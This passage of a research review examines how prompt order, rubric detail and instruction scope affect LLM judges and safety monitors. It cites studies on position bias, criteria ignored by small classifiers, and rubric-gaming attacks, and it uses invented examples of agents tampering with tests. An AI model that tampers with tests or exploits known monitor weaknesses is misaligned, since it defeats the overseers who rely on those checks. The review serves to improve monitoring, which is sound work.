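| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

The direction of the bias depends on the model, so no single order of the scores suits every judge. Reducing the scale from five levels to two did not remove the bias, and made it stronger for five of the six judges. A monitor that chooses between descriptions of "safe" and "unsafe" could therefore have this bias too.

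In this experiment the score descriptions came after the text, so their hidden states could reflect it, unlike those of the answer options in Ok and Lee's passage-last prompt. The judges still showed position bias, so moving a rubric to the end of the prompt does not by itself remove that bias.

Changes to the prompt helped only a little. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options reduced a measure of the bias by 1 percent, and asking it to check the options step by step reduced it by 8 percent. Showing two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by 34 percent. More reasoning effort in the GPT-OSS models had no consistent effect. Averaging over different orders worked better. Averaging over three orders gave 70 percent of the improvement in agreement with human raters that averaging over ten gave, though the improvement was clear mainly for judges with a strong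 bias.

Xu and colleagues also had judges score several criteria in one reply, with the list of criteria before the text. A criterion's position in the list significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, by as much as 0.80 points on the five-point scale. The judges wrote their scores in the order of the list, so the effect may come from early scores influencing later ones rather than from how the judges read the text. Either way, a monitor that works through a checklist in one reply may give a different verdict on tampering depending on whether it judges honesty first.

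Such shifts can change which response ranks first. When Xu and colleagues ranked four responses to the same prompt, averaging scores across prompt orders instead of using the standard order changed the top response in 15 to 41 percent of cases. Some of these changes may only have broken ties, which are common when a judge gives whole-number scores to four texts.

Safety classifiers that receive a written policy have a similar problem. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) changed only the order of the rules in the policy. Consistency in the table is the average agreement among a model's verdicts on the same sample under different rule orders.

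| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, other orders | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.60% | 72.83% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.25% | 77.68% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.70% | 67.07% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65% | 74.23% | 86.7% |

Reasoning made Qwen3-4B more consistent, but reordering the rules still changed its verdicts while barely changing its average accuracy. Comparing only the average accuracy of task-first and task-last prompts could likewise miss changed verdicts.

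Li and colleagues ran another test that would be a useful control in any experiment on order. They took content that violated a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to apply written policies, changed its verdict in only 36 percent of cases, compared with 64 percent for the ordinary Qwen3-4B and 82 percent for Qwen3-4B with reasoning. If a monitor gives the same verdict with or without the relevant rule, finding that the rule's position makes no difference is weak evidence that order doesn't matter.

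### Using order changes as a warning sign

An operator can also use a verdict's sensitivity to order as a sign that it may be wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimated how likely a panel of LLM judges was to be wrong about a particular item, without knowing the right answer. Their risk score combines how uncertain the panel is, how far individual judges depart from what the other judges' responses predict, and, where the data allow, how much the verdicts change when the two responses under comparison are swapped or the criterion is reworded. The criterion always came after the responses, so the study did not compare task-first with task-last prompts.

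Across five benchmarks, the panels were wrong on an average of 14.7 percent of the items in the half that the score rated safest, compared with 17.4 percent for the half rated safest by the best simpler measure of uncertainty. Sensitivity to altered conditions seems to contribute to this advantage. In a benchmark of chatbot comparisons where the researchers could swap the responses, the score's AUROC was 0.696, against 0.674 for the best alternative. In the two benchmarks without alterations, the advantage was only 0.004 and 0.007. In one case, every judge on the panel chose the wrong response, so the vote showed no disagreement, but the estimated effect of swapping the responses was among the largest in the benchmark.

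The same idea could work for monitors. An operator could run the monitor on each transcript twice, once with the task before the transcript and once with it after, and send the transcript to a human reviewer if the verdicts differ. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would roughly double the compute needed for monitoring.

### Reasons before the score

The order of the output matters as well, because a score can depend on written reasons only if the reasons come first. In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) had four GPT models rate 25 sets of dialogues for problems such as repetition and contradiction, from 1 for none to 10 for severe. The dialogues came before the task description. One version of GPT-4 averaged 3.13 when it wrote only a score, 3.26 when it wrote the score and then its reasons, and 5.34 when it wrote the reasons first. A later version of GPT-4 was an exception,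 averaging 7.69 with the score first and 7.54 with the reasons first.

The higher scores may have been more accurate, since every set of dialogues had at least one problem. But Chen and colleagues did not compare the scores with human ratings. They also had no problem-free dialogues, so they could not test whether writing reasons first makes a judge report problems that don't exist, which would mean more false alarms from a monitor.

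*Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) provides some evidence that judges are more accurate when they write an analysis before their rating. These judges did better on 85 percent of the evaluation measures than judges that rated first. When judges rated first, the reasons they then gave did not always match the rating.

These are old models, and a current model that reasons before it answers has already worked through the evidence when it writes a score. The order of the output still matters for cheap monitors that run without reasoning. Telling such a monitor to consider the evidence first may not be enough. Ba and colleagues used one criterion that told judges to check the facts "internally" and then answer with a single letter, which left no room to write out the check. Yang and colleagues included a format that required a monitor to quote its evidence whenever it reported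 misbehaviour. Putting the quotation before the verdict makes the monitor find the relevant lines before it decides. A quotation that follows the verdict can't change it, though a human reviewer can still check the quoted evidence.

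## What changes when a judge is told more about what to look for

A task statement can be as short as a request to rate quality or as long as several pages of criteria. More detail specifies which faults count, but it may also narrow what the judge reports.

### From a generic prompt to a full rubric

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) compared increasingly detailed prompts on models that are now old. It used eight datasets of texts that people had rated on 34 criteria, such as fluency, empathy and logical correctness. One prompt asked only for a quality score from 1 to 5. Another named the criterion without defining it, and a third added a definition and a description of each score. The criterion always came after the text. The table gives the correlation between each judge's scores and the human ratings, where 1 is perfect.

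| Judge | Generic | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

The average correlation over these six judges rises from 0.304 to 0.341 when the prompt names the criterion, and to 0.358 with the full rubric. Some gain from naming the criterion is unsurprising, because the judge otherwise has to rate "quality" without being told that the researchers will compare its score with ratings of empathy. The full rubric added little for GPT-4 Turbo and lowered Phi-3's correlation.

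Results differ widely between criteria, which the averages don't show. The next table includes a baseline that gives the model no instructions and uses its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the text.

| Criterion | No instructions | Generic | Named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.430 | 0.310 | 0.314 | 0.312 |
| Naturalness | 0.274 | 0.454 | 0.458 | 0.466 |
| Insightfulness | 0.266 | 0.327 | 0.444 | 0.339 |
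| Harmlessness | 1.000 | 0.486 | 0.749 | 0.928 |

For fluency, instructions made no difference, and perplexity alone did better than any prompt. Each added level of detail helped a great deal for harmlessness, the criterion closest to monitoring. But a perfect correlation in the first column suggests that very few texts had a harmlessness rating, so the harmlessness figures may not be reliable.

Murugadoss and colleagues found that the full rubric helped most with criteria about how engaging a text is, which are less standard than fluency. In one dataset of invented stories, the correlation rose from 0.193 with the generic prompt to 0.340 with the full rubric. The same change raised it from 0.294 to 0.392 on reasoning problems, but only from 0.345 to 0.376 on news summaries. For logical correctness, the choice of model mattered more. GPT-4 reached 0.68, while Llama 3 70B reached only 0.34,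 because the weaker models gave high scores to wrong solutions.

A monitor can probably recognise test tampering from a short description, but it can't work out a company's 5 percent rule from the rule's name.

### Detailed instructions for newer judges

Later studies also found that criteria help, though how much depends on the task. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) gave judges a reference answer and a five-level rubric. Removing the criteria lowered GPT-4o's correlation with human scores from 0.666 to 0.591, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.641 to 0.555. Describing only the lowest and highest scores worked as well as describing all five. Having GPT-4o write out its reasoning made almost no difference when it had both the criteria and the reference answer. When it had neither, writing out its reasoning raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487, so reasoning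 can partly make up for missing instructions.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) is the most recent comparison. It tested ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with a minimal prompt and two longer ones that added instructions and examples. The longest prompt raised agreement with human ratings of sentence toxicity from 0.910 to 0.941, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on sentiment stayed at about 0.96.

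The same judges also decided whether 600 answers to hard exam questions matched the verified answers. They were right 96.5 percent of the time on average, and the level of detail in the prompt barely changed this. But with detailed prompts, the share of errors in which the judge accepted a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points. A judge with average accuracy makes about 21 errors in 600, so roughly six of those changed from wrong acceptances to wrong rejections. In a monitor, the equivalent change would be fewer misses and more false alarms.

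More detail can also make a judge worse. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had judges score each criterion of an essay rubric in a separate call, with and without added context and three examples. For one essay task, the additions raised GPT-4o's agreement with human scores for organisation from 0.497 to 0.544 but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.547 to 0.529. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, found that one of their own rubrics made a 32-billion-parameter judge less accurate than no rubric. A developer therefore has to test a longer task statement on the model that will use it.

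### Whether the verdict depends on the criterion

A detailed criterion helps only if the judge applies it to the text. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had judged whether answers to health questions met criteria written by clinicians. A classifier given only the wording of the criteria, without the answers, predicted the model's verdicts better than chance.

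This alone doesn't show that the judge was biased. Few answers will meet a criterion that demands an exact dose, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the wording. Bagaria and colleagues therefore reversed the meaning of criteria while keeping the conversation and the answer the same. The verdict should have changed every time, but it changed in only 16.8 percent of cases for answers from one model and 32.2 percent for answers from another. In a second test, they kept the criterion and replaced an answer that met it with one that violated it. The verdict changed in 37.7 percent of 493 pairs.

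A small model wrote the reversed criteria and the paired answers, so some reversals may have been faulty, although the researchers checked them. The failures are still too frequent to dismiss, and they resemble those of DynaGuard, which often kept its verdict after Li and colleagues deleted the relevant rule. If a small monitor gives the same verdict under opposite criteria, making its criteria more precise will do little to improve its verdicts.

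Specific criteria may also be easier to exploit. Roy and colleagues had a model write responses that would score well on a criterion while violating its intent. These attacks succeeded 46.4 percent of the time against their detailed rubric and 33.0 percent against a rubric with four broad criteria. They attribute the difference to precise wording, which gives the attacker a precise target. However, the attacks succeeded 51.7 percent of the time against another short, general rubric, so specificity can't be the whole explanation. Adding exclusions and limits to the detailed criteria reduced the success rate against them to 36.0 percent. This matters for a monitor if the agent can read or guess the task statement.

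### Cues, and a label that changes after the verdict

A task statement may also contain information that should not affect the verdict, such as the name of the model under review. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested the effect of such cues on five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most experiments, each judge compared two summaries with the same content, both written by the same language model. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older method that extracts sentences.

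Judges that gave a direct verdict chose each summary about half the time without labels, but with labels, Mistral-7B chose the first summary in all 1,000 cases. Even when false labels didn't change Mistral's verdict, about 43 percent of its explanations used language that matched the labels.

A judge's explanation may not mention the cue that influenced its verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) therefore measures both how often swapping a cue changes the verdict and how often the judge's stated reason mentions the cue.

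In one condition of Tapwal and colleagues' study, called Reveal-After, the judge gave a verdict with the labels swapped, then received the correct labels and judged again. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed under three procedures. In the last procedure, the judge wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations, and then had to score the summaries from those notes alone.

| Judge | Direct verdict | Criteria named | Notes before scores |
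|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 85 | 80 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78 | 80 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 76 | 76 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83 | 82 | 18 |
| Zephyr-7B | 82 | 80 | 15 |

In Reveal-After, the judge had the false labels from the start and had already committed to a verdict. Despite its name, Reveal-After therefore doesn't test the effect of giving a judge a cue only after it has read the transcript. A clean test of timing would withhold the labels during the first reading.

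The labels don't seem to explain the changed verdicts either. Mistral chose the same summary in all 1,000 cases with correct labels, and again in all 1,000 with false ones. If it had preferred one label, swapping the labels would have reversed its choice. Perhaps the judge treated the correction as a sign that its first verdict was wrong. A monitor might likewise change a sound verdict because of a follow-up question.

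Writing notes first made verdicts much more stable, but partly because the judges then called 82 to 94 percent of the unlabelled pairs a tie, which left few preferences to change. Ties were usually right here, since two people who checked 100 pairs marked 94 and 92 of them as ties. The experiment can't show whether the procedure would also hide real differences.

Naming the criteria without requiring notes did not protect against the effect of padding. Adding redundant text to one summary shifted verdicts towards it by 9 to 14 percentage points with named criteria but no notes, 4 to 11 when the judge gave a direct verdict, and at most 2 when it wrote notes first.

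### What a narrow target leaves out

A specific question can also lead a model to leave out serious problems it would otherwise report. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 radiology descriptions, each containing a lung nodule and a more dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung. The table shows the share of cases in which a model reported the dangerous finding under each instruction.

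| Model | Report all significant findings | Work up the nodule in detail | Report only the nodule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | about 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | about 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The zeros in the last column show that the models followed an instruction to mention nothing else. The middle column is more worrying, because models asked for a detailed work-up were still free to warn about a collapsed lung.

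Larger models did not reliably avoid the problem. In 24 of the scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the finding in at most 9 percent of cases under the two narrow instructions, and GPT-5 never reported it, though many of its replies were empty. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83 to 96 percent of cases, even under an instruction that forbade other findings.

Shin compares this with people who miss what they aren't looking for, but the models may have recognised the finding and left it out of the answer. Replies to a single narrow question averaged 189 characters, compared with 1,770 for the open request. When Claude Haiku was asked three questions about the nodule instead of one, its replies grew longer and the rate at which it reported the finding rose from zero to 88 percent.

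*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) gives more direct evidence, from a production system, that a judge can notice a fault and still fail to report it properly. The paper studied the judge of an agent that takes food orders. The judge's rubric had three categories: intent, brand voice and personalisation. Human reviewers found 30 recurring faults, and half of them, including mishandled order confirmations, fitted none of these categories.

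The judge could also write a note about a suspected bug, and did so for 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with confirmations or the shopping cart. The rubric had no suitable place for these problems, and the judge filed 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice. The system ignored the rubric scores when it decided whether a conversation passed, so no conversation failed.

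A yes/no monitor has even less room to report other problems, such as the false claim in entry 7 of the invented transcript. Adding an "anything else" field would let the monitor report them without making the main question vaguer.

### False alarms from a general instruction

An open field can produce false alarms. The food-ordering judge suspected a bug in 57 percent of conversations, but of the two people who labelled a sample of 80 conversations, one found faults in 19 percent and the other in 11 percent. Unless that sample was unusual, many of the judge's notes were wrong.

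Shin also tested false alarms, using 11 medical images. When asked to describe everything, including anything unexpected or artificial, GPT-4o reported an artificial object in 36 percent of images that had none. The Claude models did so in 0 to 18 percent. When asked to count ribs, no model reported a nonexistent object. These rates are rough because there were so few images.

*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on telling clinical notes with an error from matching notes without one. Most failures came from a tendency to answer that a note contained an error. On one dataset, the model had pointed to the right sentence in the flawed note in an average of 70 percent of these failures. The models were much better at finding a suspicious passage than at deciding whether it was a fault.

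Models also have trouble noticing what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the best judges found only 24.6 to 36.9 percent of omissions in clinical notes, with false-alarm rates of 2.7 and 6.2 percent. A monitor given an open instruction might therefore miss that an agent skipped a required check. A list of required steps would give the monitor something to compare the transcript with.

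### A worked example

In an invented example, a tester has 20 transcripts in which an agent tampered with a test, 30 with other serious faults, and 1,000 clean ones. The tester tells one monitor to look for test tampering and another to report anything the agent did wrong.

| Monitor | Tampering found (of 20) | Other faults found (of 30) | Clean transcripts flagged (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific target | 18 | 3 | 10 |
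| General instruction | 14 | 21 | 120 |
| General instruction, higher threshold | 8 | 12 | 10 |

The specific monitor finds 90 percent of tampering, and the general monitor finds 70 percent. Across all faults, the specific monitor finds only 42 percent and the general monitor 70 percent, but the general monitor also flags 12 times as many clean transcripts. At the same false-alarm rate, they find almost the same number of faults (21 and 20), but not the same ones. Which monitor is better depends on how much the faults that the specific monitor wasn't told to look for matter.

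The specific monitor also gives a misleading picture of how common faults are. It flags 31 of 1,050 transcripts, or 3.0 percent, while 4.8 percent contain a fault. Zhang and colleagues discuss a standard correction, which in the terms used here is

true fault rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With a detection rate of 42 percent over all faults, the formula gives (0.0295 − 0.01) / (0.42 − 0.01), or 4.8 percent. With the 90 percent rate for tampering, it gives 2.2 percent. But the tester knows the 42 percent rate only because someone has already found the unlisted faults. If a monitor flags nothing, as the food-ordering system did, the correction can't recover the true rate.

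### An open reading followed by specific questions

A two-pass design is meant to keep the benefits of both general and specific instructions. In the first pass, the monitor reads the transcript with a general instruction and lists anything that may be wrong, with a quotation for each item. In the second, it answers the specific questions and checks each listed item against a precise criterion.

In the worked example, flagging a transcript when either monitor flags it might catch 41 of the 50 faults, but with about 125 false alarms. If the second pass kept nine in ten of the real faults from the open reading and rejected nine in ten of the false ones, the design would catch about 39 faults with about 20 false alarms. If it rejected only half of the false ones, there would be 60 to 70 false alarms. The value of the design therefore depends on how well the second pass judges a passage that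 the first has already found, which was the weak step for the models that read clinical notes.

Shin also tested the passes in the opposite order. GPT-4o mini first wrote a narrow report on the nodule, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then looked for omissions, using the report and the original description. GPT-4o mini missed the dangerous finding in all 24 scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught it every time. In 24 scenarios without such a finding, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised three false alerts, none of them for a made-up acute condition. Switching models may have helped, but GPT-4o mini had itself reported nearly all such findings when given an open instruction, so the open instruction probably accounts for much of the gain.

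*Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of judges for research agents, also provides some support for combining two kinds of reading. Judging single steps or passages worked better for local faults, such as missing evidence, while judging the whole record worked better for faults that depend on context, such as drifting off topic.

The second pass could also introduce errors. The Reveal-After results suggest that new information after a verdict can make a judge abandon it, whether or not it should. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping the first list unchanged and requiring a quotation for any new finding, much as the notes-first procedure does. The operator could also ask the specific questions in a separate prompt that leaves out the first list. The two passes then can't influence each other, but the monitor also can't use the first to check the second.

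None of these experiments compares an open reading followed by specific questions with two runs of the same specific prompt, so some of the benefit of a second pass could come just from giving the monitor another chance to find the fault.

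## Studies of people questioned before they read

The case for telling a monitor its task first draws on a comparison with human readers. Psychologists have long tested whether people read better when they know the question. In the usual experiment, one group sees some questions before reading a text, another group only reads, and everyone takes a test afterwards. The first group does better on the questions it saw in advance and, on average, about as well as the other group on the rest of the text.

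In these experiments, the questions appear again in the final test, so one group sees them both before and after the text and the other only after. The results can suggest whether a monitor gains from seeing its task before the transcript as well as after it, which Abhinandan and colleagues tested with images. They can't show whether giving the task only before the transcript is better than giving it only after.

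### Adjunct questions

In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers added questions to teaching texts to see how they changed what students learned. These adjunct questions are called prequestions when they come before the passage that answers them and postquestions when they come after it. Ernst Rothkopf compared the two positions in 1966, as Matuschak recounts in *Rothkopf, E. Z. (1966). Learning from Written Instructive Materials*. Rothkopf's final test also included new questions about other details of the same passages. A better score on a new question suggests that the student read the passage differently, whereas a better score on a repeated question may come just from practice.

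Matuschak's *Adjunct questions improve comprehension of related but untested content* reports that Rothkopf got similar results on the new questions by telling students to read "slowly and carefully". Some of the benefit of adjunct questions may therefore come from reading more carefully in general, rather than from having a particular target.

Other researchers varied where they placed the questions. Boyd (1970), in *Combining identical sets of pre- and postquestions in prose learning*, put the same questions before and after a text. Lawrence Frase placed questions within a text, just before or just after the information that answered them, and found that people remembered more when the questions came after. Latimier, Riegert and colleagues (2019), in *Does pre-testing promote better retention than post-testing?*, say Frase's work only partly tested whether to question people before or after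 they learn, because the questions interrupted the reading.

*The Effects of Adjunct Questions on Prose Learning* (Hamaker, 1986) reviewed studies in which people were asked questions before or after the passages they read. These questions strongly improved scores on test questions that repeated them, and improved scores on related test questions to a lesser extent. But factual questions asked before reading lowered scores on unrelated test questions, as did factual questions asked after reading when study time was controlled. When study time was unlimited, factual questions asked after reading raised scores on unrelated test questions, perhaps because readers could reread the text without losing time for other material.

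Hamaker also found that "higher order" questions, which ask for more than a stated fact, had broader benefits than factual ones. The average distance between a question and the relevant passage made no difference to the size of the effects.

### The size of the prequestion effect

*Guessing as a learning intervention* (St. Hilaire, Chan and Ahn, 2023) combined the results of 76 published and unpublished sources, with nearly 8,000 participants. It included only experiments in which readers had to find the answers for themselves among other material. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations.

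| Final test questions | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval | Share of effects above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the prequestions | 0.54 | 0.42 to 0.66 | 85% |
| About other material in the text | 0.04 | −0.04 to 0.11 | 54% |

Test scores in these studies typically had a standard deviation of 17 to 19 percentage points, so an effect of 0.54 standard deviations equals about 10 points. Correcting for a possible bias towards publishing positive results reduced the estimated effect only to 0.45.

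In *Interpolated pretesting can boost memory of related and distinct prose materials*, Kliegl and Bäuml (2024) had 72 people read four passages of about 140 words each on the Big Bang. Before each passage, half of them tried to answer seven questions about it, with ten seconds per question. They then had 2 minutes and 20 seconds to read the passage, while the others had 3 minutes and 30 seconds, so both groups spent the same total time. A day later, the questioned group answered 34.9 percent of the questions correctly and the other group 21.3 percent. In a second experiment, with 72 new participants and four passages on unrelated subjects, the figures were 63.4 and 49.4 percent.

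Almost all the early guesses were wrong, and Kliegl and Bäuml left out the few correct ones, so prior knowledge can't explain the gain. The benefit did not shrink from the early passages to the later ones, although participants must have noticed that they kept guessing wrong. However, the final test contained only questions that the first group had already seen, so it didn't measure how well participants remembered the rest of each passage. The seven questions also covered most of each 140-word passage, whereas a monitor's question usually concerns a tiny part of a transcript.

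The kind of question may matter more for monitoring. St. Hilaire and colleagues found an average effect of 0.58 for factual prequestions, whose answers the text states, and 0.28 for conceptual ones, which require inference. The difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07). *When Pretesting Fails to Enhance Learning* (Hausman and Rhodes, 2018) used conceptual questions, such as what happens when carbon dioxide levels in the atmosphere rise. To answer, a reader has to connect carbon dioxide to warming, warming to melting glaciers, and melting glaciers to sea level. The question about test tampering in the invented transcript also requires inference.

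### Questions before the text, after it, or both

Latimier and colleagues divided 285 adults, most of whom knew little about DNA, into three equal groups for a short online course on the subject. One group took a quiz before reading each module, another took it afterwards, and the third read each module twice. All took a final test seven days later, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers.

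| Group | Questions from the quizzes | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Read twice | 52.9 | 37.3 |
| Quiz, then read | 59.5 | 37.1 |
| Read, then quiz | 66.2 | 42.8 |

Taking the quiz before reading helped only with the questions in it, while taking it afterwards helped more with those questions and also helped with questions that weren't in it. Training typically took about 18 minutes for the group that read twice, 43 for the group quizzed first and 36 for the group quizzed last. Time can't explain why the quiz worked better after reading, which took less time than quizzing first, but it may explain part of the advantage both quiz groups had over the group that read twice. Latimier and colleagues found that the differences remained after they adjusted for time, but it is hard to separate the effect of time from that of the quizzes when the groups differed so much in both.

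*Metacognitive awareness of the pretesting effect improves with self-regulation support* (Pan and Rivers, 2023) cites four experiments by Pan and Sana in which people remembered passages better when they were tested before reading than when they were tested afterwards. The advantage was 0.30 standard deviations, about as large as the one Latimier and colleagues found for the opposite order. The disagreement may be partly because Pan and Sana gave the final test within 48 hours instead of after a week. Recalling something just after reading it is thought to slow forgetting, which should matter more after a longer delay.

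Neither result for students is strong evidence about whether a monitor's task should come before or after the transcript. A quiz after reading helps people on another test days later because they practise recalling the text, but a monitor gives its verdict once and has no later test.

*Prequestions do not enhance the benefits of retrieval in a STEM classroom* (Geller, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) more closely resembles the choice between stating a task both before and after a transcript and stating it only after. In 15 meetings of a chemical engineering course, the instructor asked one question at the start of class and repeated it at the end, along with a second question asked only at the end. A weekly quiz contained both questions and a third that the 62 students had not seen. Students remembered material tested at the end of class 30 percent better than untested material from the same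 lesson. Also asking the question at the start gave no further benefit.

The study was not an entirely fair test of prequestions. When the questions for a lesson differed in difficulty, Geller and colleagues used the hardest as the prequestion, though the difference was small and they adjusted for it. The assigned reading covered the concepts in the questions, so students who had done it had already seen the material. Both questions also concerned the same lesson, so if the prequestion made students more attentive to the whole lesson, scores on both would have risen and the comparison would not have shown the effect.

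Geller and colleagues summarise an earlier classroom study by McDaniel and colleagues that found small gains. Middle-school students answered 78 percent of end-of-lesson questions correctly on material they had been asked about earlier and 76 percent on other material. In a second experiment, the scores were 84 and 79 percent. A laboratory study by Richland and colleagues had found a gap of 25 percentage points. Geller and colleagues suggest that in a lesson of 50 minutes or more, students may lose track of the question before they reach the part that answers it. A monitoring prompt might have a similar problem if the question is far from the evidence, although Hamaker found no effect of distance in texts.

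### Whether prequestions harm the rest of the text

On average, prequestions don't make people learn less of the material they weren't asked about. The effect is 0.04, which is close to zero, and its confidence interval makes a large average loss unlikely. Latimier and colleagues also found almost no difference: the group that took the quiz first scored 37.1 percent, and the group that read twice scored 37.3 percent.

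An average near zero could still conceal real harm in some experiments and real gains in others. The effects in the meta-analysis varied more than chance would explain. If one takes the estimated spread at face value, the true effect in 95 percent of experiments like these would be between about −0.5 and 0.6. St. Hilaire and colleagues looked for conditions that might explain the variation, and these differences were significant:

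| Comparison | Effect on unquestioned material (g) |
|---|---|
| Related to the prequestions / unrelated | 0.17 / 0.01 |
| Video or audio / text | 0.17 / −0.01 |
| All questions before the material / questions before each part | 0.11 / −0.06 |
| Experimenter sets the study time / learner sets it | 0.11 / −0.05 |
| Study from 2006 or later / earlier study | 0.15 / −0.09 |

None of the negative averages differs reliably from zero. The comparisons are also between different experiments, so a difference that seems to come from one condition may be due to another. For example, newer studies more often test material related to the prequestions, which may be why they show more benefit.

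Hamaker found that factual prequestions harmed the learning of unrelated material. This still fits the pattern, because Hamaker had only the older studies to draw on. In one of these, by Sagaria and Di Vesta, participants copied out a question before or after each paragraph and learned less of the material that the questions did not cover. Harm therefore seems most likely when narrow factual questions come shortly before each part of a text and the rest of the text has little to do with them.

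Time pressure probably worsens the effect of advance questions on material they don't cover. In experiments that set the reading time, this effect was lower by about 0.2 for every additional 50 words per minute that participants had to read. A hurried reader who is looking for an answer may skim everything else. A reader who controls the pace may stop paying attention after finding the answer, which a fixed reading time may prevent.

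A language model doesn't skim in this sense, because it puts every token through the same layers whatever the task. An early question could still change what the model encodes about unrelated entries, but the human results give little reason to expect a large loss from that alone.

The studies also do not test whether people volunteer information they were not asked for, which a monitor is likely to have trouble doing. They measure what people learned of the material outside the initial questions by asking about it directly, but nobody asks a monitor about faults outside its question. In Shin's radiology cases, models often left out findings they were not asked about. The absence of harm in the human studies therefore does not show that a monitor with a narrow question will report other faults.

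### Attention, curiosity and wrong guesses

Most researchers attribute the effect to attention. A reader who remembers the question recognises the relevant passage and reads it more carefully. St. Hilaire and colleagues point out that this comes close to restating the result without also explaining why the question draws attention to the passage. They consider two reasons, that readers remember the question and that they become curious about the answer. A different kind of explanation is that trying to answer helps, even when the answer is wrong.

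The best evidence that prequestions work by directing attention comes from St. Hilaire and Carpenter's study of people taking notes on a video lecture. Prequestions helped only with answers that participants had written down. On the other questions, participants did about as well as people who had seen no prequestions. The study did not control what people wrote down, so the notes may partly reflect which answers were easy to understand.

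Reading times are harder to interpret. In *Distribution of Reading Time When Questions Are Asked About a Restricted Category*, Reynolds, Standiford and Anderson (1978) gave readers questions about only one type of information in a text. The readers learned that type better and spent longer on the parts that contained it. But in some eye-tracking studies, people spent less time on the passages that answered their prequestions. Researchers have taken both results as support for the attention explanation, arguing in the second case that the question had prepared readers to process the passage faster. St. Hilaire and colleagues object that reading times can't test an explanation that is compatible with either result.

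Questions asked before reading might also work by shifting readers' attention from one part of the text to another. Taylor (1996), in *Attentional and Non-attentional Effects of Prequestioning*, describes this as the consensus of the time and challenges it. If it were the whole explanation, questioned readers would usually learn less than other readers about the material the questions didn't cover, but the meta-analysis shows that they usually don't.

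It is uncertain how much the benefit of prequestions depends on remembering them. One study found that people who recalled the prequestions better also benefited more from them. If the benefit depends mainly on memory, asking fewer questions, or asking them shortly before the relevant part, should also help more. In the meta-analysis, neither made a significant difference to learning of the questioned material.

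Curiosity has less support as an explanation. Bull and Dizney found that prequestions helped only when they presented a puzzle, such as why high-caste Balinese sent their daughters to train as teachers if teaching is usually a middle-class job. The same question without the puzzle did not help. In an older study by Berlyne, people learned more from the questions whose answers they most wanted to know, but those questions may have differed in other ways. St. Hilaire and colleagues predicted that conceptual questions would make people more curious than factual ones, but the conceptual questions had the smaller effect.

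Pan and Rivers describe several ways a wrong guess could help. The guess may bring related ideas to mind, the correction may trigger learning, or the wrong answer may later remind the person of the right one. In their first experiment, people either studied a pair of related words for five seconds or saw the first word for five seconds, guessed the second, and then studied the pair for five seconds. They remembered more pairs after guessing, by about half a standard deviation, even though nearly all the guesses were wrong. Nobody had to search for the answer, so knowing where to look can't explain the benefit. The longer exposure to the first word might explain some of it.

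Studies using texts give conflicting evidence on guessing. In the meta-analysis by St. Hilaire and colleagues, the average effect was 0.65 when readers had to guess and 0.22, not clearly above zero, when they only read the questions. Whether readers had to guess was the strongest influence on the effect that the meta-analysis found. Wrong guesses might explain the difference, but guessing could equally make people remember the question better or become more curious. The studies that required guesses may also have differed from the others in other ways.

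### Being told what to look for, without guessing

A monitor receives a task statement but doesn't attempt a verdict before it reads the transcript, so the nearest human equivalent is a reader who learns what to look for but makes no guess. *Does Covert Prequestioning Enhance Learning?* (Rivers, Berdelis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 315 students and two passages of about 1,100 words, one on Saturn and one on Yellowstone National Park.

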